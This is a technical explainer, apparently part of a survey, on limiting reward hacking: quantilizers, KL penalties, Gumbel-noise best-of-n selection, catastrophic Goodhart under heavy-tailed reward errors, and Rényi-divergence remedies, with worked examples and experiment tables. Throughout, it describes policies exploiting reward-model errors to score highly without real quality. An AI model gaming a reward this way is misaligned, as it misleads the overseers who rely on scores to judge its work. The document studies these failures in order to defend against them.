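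An imitator is uncertain about what people would do in unfamiliar situations. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) shows how an optimizer with a KL penalty can exploit this uncertainty by taking strange actions that the imitator can't confidently rule out. The paper proposes a more pessimistic imitator, which assigns probability to an action only where its plausible models of the demonstrator support that action, and an agent that can decline to act and ask for help.

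People may also change their behavior in response to the rule. A comment on *when to use quantilization* compares quantilization to pass-or-fail pay for teachers, under which good teachers can stop coaching because they expect to pass anyway. The reply is that if all teachers coach as much as they can, there is no limit to how misleading their scores can be. A quantilizer that picks teachers from the top 10% would then sample from a base distribution that its own rule had made worse.

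Harm can also build up over many steps. Suppose a harmful plan has six steps, each of which has a 10% base probability and the highest score at that point. Under the base distribution, the whole plan happens once in a million tries. An agent that uses a 10% quantilizer at every step will carry it out every time. If the agent quantilizes over complete plans instead, the harmful plan happens at most once in 100,000 tries. Comparing complete plans can be difficult, but *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions and gives an efficient algorithm, assuming costs are independent.

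A quantilizer also gives up performance, because it rarely finds an excellent action that the base distribution almost never takes. Approximating one by keeping the best of several samples takes about 1/q samples, so halving q doubles the computation. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* concludes that the gain in ability may not justify the extra computation.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) warns that reducing q may seem to improve performance until the agent suddenly fails. In the three-response example, the quantilizer's average quality falls from 0.88 with q at 51% to 0.80 at 10% and 0.4 at 2%, although its average score keeps rising. The average quality at 51% is better than best-of-n achieves with any number of draws. *Embedded Agency* adds that a quantilizer has no particular reason to make the agents it builds quantilizers too.

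### When a pass mark makes a quantilizer

A coarse reward can produce quantilization. If a scorer gives 1 to every response above a cutoff and 0 to the rest, sampling from the base distribution until a response scores 1 is the same as quantilizing, with q equal to the share of responses that pass.

With more than two reward levels, a quantilizer's cutoff may fall within a group of tied actions. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a formula that shares the remaining probability among the tied actions in proportion to their base probabilities. Suppose 4% of responses score 2 and 20% score 1. A 10% quantilizer then has a 40% chance of picking a response that scored 2 and a 60% chance of picking one that scored 1. The same formula would apply to the levels that reward clustering produces.

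Training on a pass-or-fail reward with a KL penalty has a similar effect. With a penalty of strength λ, the best policy makes each passing response

e^(1/λ) / (1 − q + q × e^(1/λ))

times as likely as the reference model does. This is always less than 1/q and approaches 1/q as the penalty shrinks to zero. When q is 10% and λ is 0.5, each passing response becomes 4.5 times as likely.

Without a penalty, a pass-or-fail reward gives no such protection, because a policy that always gives the same passing response gets full reward even if that response is an exploit.

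When the pass mark is fixed, the engineer also doesn't choose q directly. On an easy prompt where half of the responses pass, no response becomes more than twice as likely. On a hard prompt where one in 1,000 passes, an exploit can become 1,000 times as likely, so the guarantee is weakest on the prompts with the fewest correct answers.

### How noise turns a maximum into a softmax

Adding noise to the scores can also make an agent favor the top-scoring option less strictly, if it chooses after seeing a single noisy draw of each score. *Privacy Without Regret* (Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury, 2026) describes a procedure that samples n responses, adds independent noise to each score and returns the response with the highest noisy score. The noise follows a Gumbel distribution with scale σ, so it is below x with probability exp(−e^(−x/σ)).

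With this noise, the chance of choosing response i from a given set is exactly

e^(rᵢ/σ) / Σ e^(rⱼ/σ),

where rᵢ is its exact score. This is softmax sampling. To see why, let gᵢ be the noise on response i and define

Tᵢ = e^(−(rᵢ + gᵢ)/σ).

The option with the highest noisy score has the smallest T. Each Tᵢ behaves like the waiting time for a random event with rate e^(rᵢ/σ), and the chance that a given event comes first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates.

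As n grows, the chosen response approaches a draw from the base distribution reweighted by e^(r/σ), which is the best policy under a KL penalty of strength σ. In the earlier example, honest work scores 0.8 and an exploit that the model uses 1% of the time scores 1.0. Ordinary best-of-n picks the exploit 63% of the time with 100 draws and almost always with 1,000. With Gumbel noise of scale 0.1, it picks the exploit at most about 7% of the time, the same rate as under the KL penalty, however many responses the engineer draws.

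The noise has this effect because the procedure uses only one draw for each response. Zero-mean noise doesn't have this effect on a learner that averages over many draws. If an engineer rescored every response many times and averaged the results, the exploit would score highest again. Instead of adding noise, she could also sample from the softmax directly.

### How much noisy selection helps

Jain and colleagues compare the average true reward from noisy selection with that of any policy an engineer might have wanted instead. They call the shortfall regret. Let ε be the reward model's typical error on ordinary responses. Let C measure how far the desired policy is from the base policy, with C = 1 if they are the same. If the number of responses is large enough, the regret is at most, up to constant factors,

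σC + ε²/σ + ε√C.

The first term is the regret from noise obscuring real differences, and the second is the regret the reward model's errors still cause. More noise raises the first and lowers the second. They balance at σ = ε/√C, where they total 3ε√C. No method that only samples and scores responses can guarantee regret below ε√C/4, so this total is within a factor of about 12 of the best possible.

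The theorem assumes that the true reward is bounded and that the reward model's errors are normally distributed. The calculation of the second term also assumes that the errors are independent of true quality, an assumption that real exploits tend to violate. A "large enough" number of responses can mean billions per prompt, as it does when the true reward ranges from 0 to 5, ε is 0.35, C is 2, and the noise scale is set to its best value of about 0.25.

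Under the same assumptions, Jain and colleagues show that noise limits how much the selected response benefits from errors. If all responses are equally good and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, ordinary best-of-n picks a response whose error averages 1.5 with 10 draws, 3.2 with 1,000 and 3.9 with 10,000. This average grows without limit as the number of draws increases. With noise of scale 1, it approaches 1.

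They tested the method by drawing 4,096 responses per prompt from Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, and using each of four reward models to select one. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy compared with Phi-3-Mini's ordinary responses.

| Test | Selection | Oasst | Gemma | Llama | Armo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Best-of-n | −5.2 | −1.9 | +7.6 | +6.5 |
| GSM8K | With noise | +0.3 | +1.2 | +6.9 | +5.8 |
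| MMLU | Best-of-n | +2.5 | +5.5 | −12.7 | +8.4 |
| MMLU | With noise | +2.3 | +4.2 | +1.9 | +3.4 |
| MATH | Best-of-n | −5.2 | +2.1 | +10.8 | +6.1 |
| MATH | With noise | +1.3 | +2.9 | +9.1 | +4.5 |

Best-of-n lowered accuracy in four of the 12 cases, and noisy selection never did. But noise reduced the gain in seven cases, by up to 5 points. The Llama reward model produced the largest gains on GSM8K and MATH but the largest loss on the MMLU questions, which covered math and chemistry. So an engineer can't tell whether a reward model needs the noise just from how well it does on another test.

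The noise was added partly for differential privacy, to protect the people whose preferences trained the reward model. A method without noise beat noisy selection in all 12 cases, and adding noise to it lowered its average result in 11. This method ignores responses that score below a threshold and weights the rest by how far their scores exceed it, so very high scores count for less than they do in a softmax. The benefit in these experiments therefore seems to come from favoring the top-scoring responses less strongly, and adding noise to the scores is only one way to do that.

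### When a few errors are enormous

Both the KL penalty and Gumbel noise rely on extreme errors being very rare. Errors are heavy-tailed when the chance of an error larger than t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that, with such errors, a policy can achieve an arbitrarily high average score while its KL divergence from the base policy is arbitrarily close to zero.

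For example, suppose a response from the base policy scores above t with probability 1/t³. A policy could raise that probability to 10/t and otherwise stay the same:

| Threshold t | Base probability of exceeding it | New probability | Rise in average score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 15 | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 0.001% | 15 | 0.0003 |

The second policy gets the same rise in score with a much smaller divergence. If the scores were normally distributed with the same variance, a divergence of 0.15 would allow a rise of less than 0.5. The policy rarely departs from its original behavior, so its true quality barely changes. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

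Kwa and colleagues also proved that if a reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and true quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit. Gao and colleagues still saw quality fall. Kwa and colleagues suggest this happened because the errors in Gao's reward models depended on quality.

The same failure can happen without a KL penalty. If responses are sampled at random from all those scoring above a cutoff, and the cutoff keeps rising, sufficiently heavy-tailed errors bring average quality back down to that of the base policy, because nearly every response that passes does so because of an error in its score. A quantilizer with a fixed q still limits the harm, since it uses only the ranking of the scores. A 10% quantilizer makes a one-in-a-billion exploit at most ten times as likely, even if the exploit scores a million. With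 Gumbel noise of scale 1, that exploit would be chosen practically every time it appeared among the candidates.

Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in two open reward models. One of them, Starling 7B, gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model. The researchers also searched for text that Starling would overrate. If a policy produced their best example 1% of the time, its average score would rise by only about 0.02, despite a large KL divergence of 13. A stronger search might find worse errors. Training won't necessarily find catastrophic policies even where they exist.

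*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proposes replacing the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence, which penalizes large increases in probability more heavily. In the example, the Rényi divergence of order 2 rises from 11.5 to 18.4 between the first policy and the second, while the KL divergence falls almost to zero. The paper proves that a fixed limit on the Rényi divergence keeps the score from growing without bound for a broad class of reward distributions, including some heavy-tailed ones. As the order increases, the divergence comes to depend only on the largest increase in any response's probability, which is what a quantilizer limits.

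A simpler remedy is to cap each response's score. Kwa and colleagues note that this prevents the catastrophe but can misrepresent the true objective. For example, if an engineer limits the rewards of a stock-trading agent, the agent will have no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.
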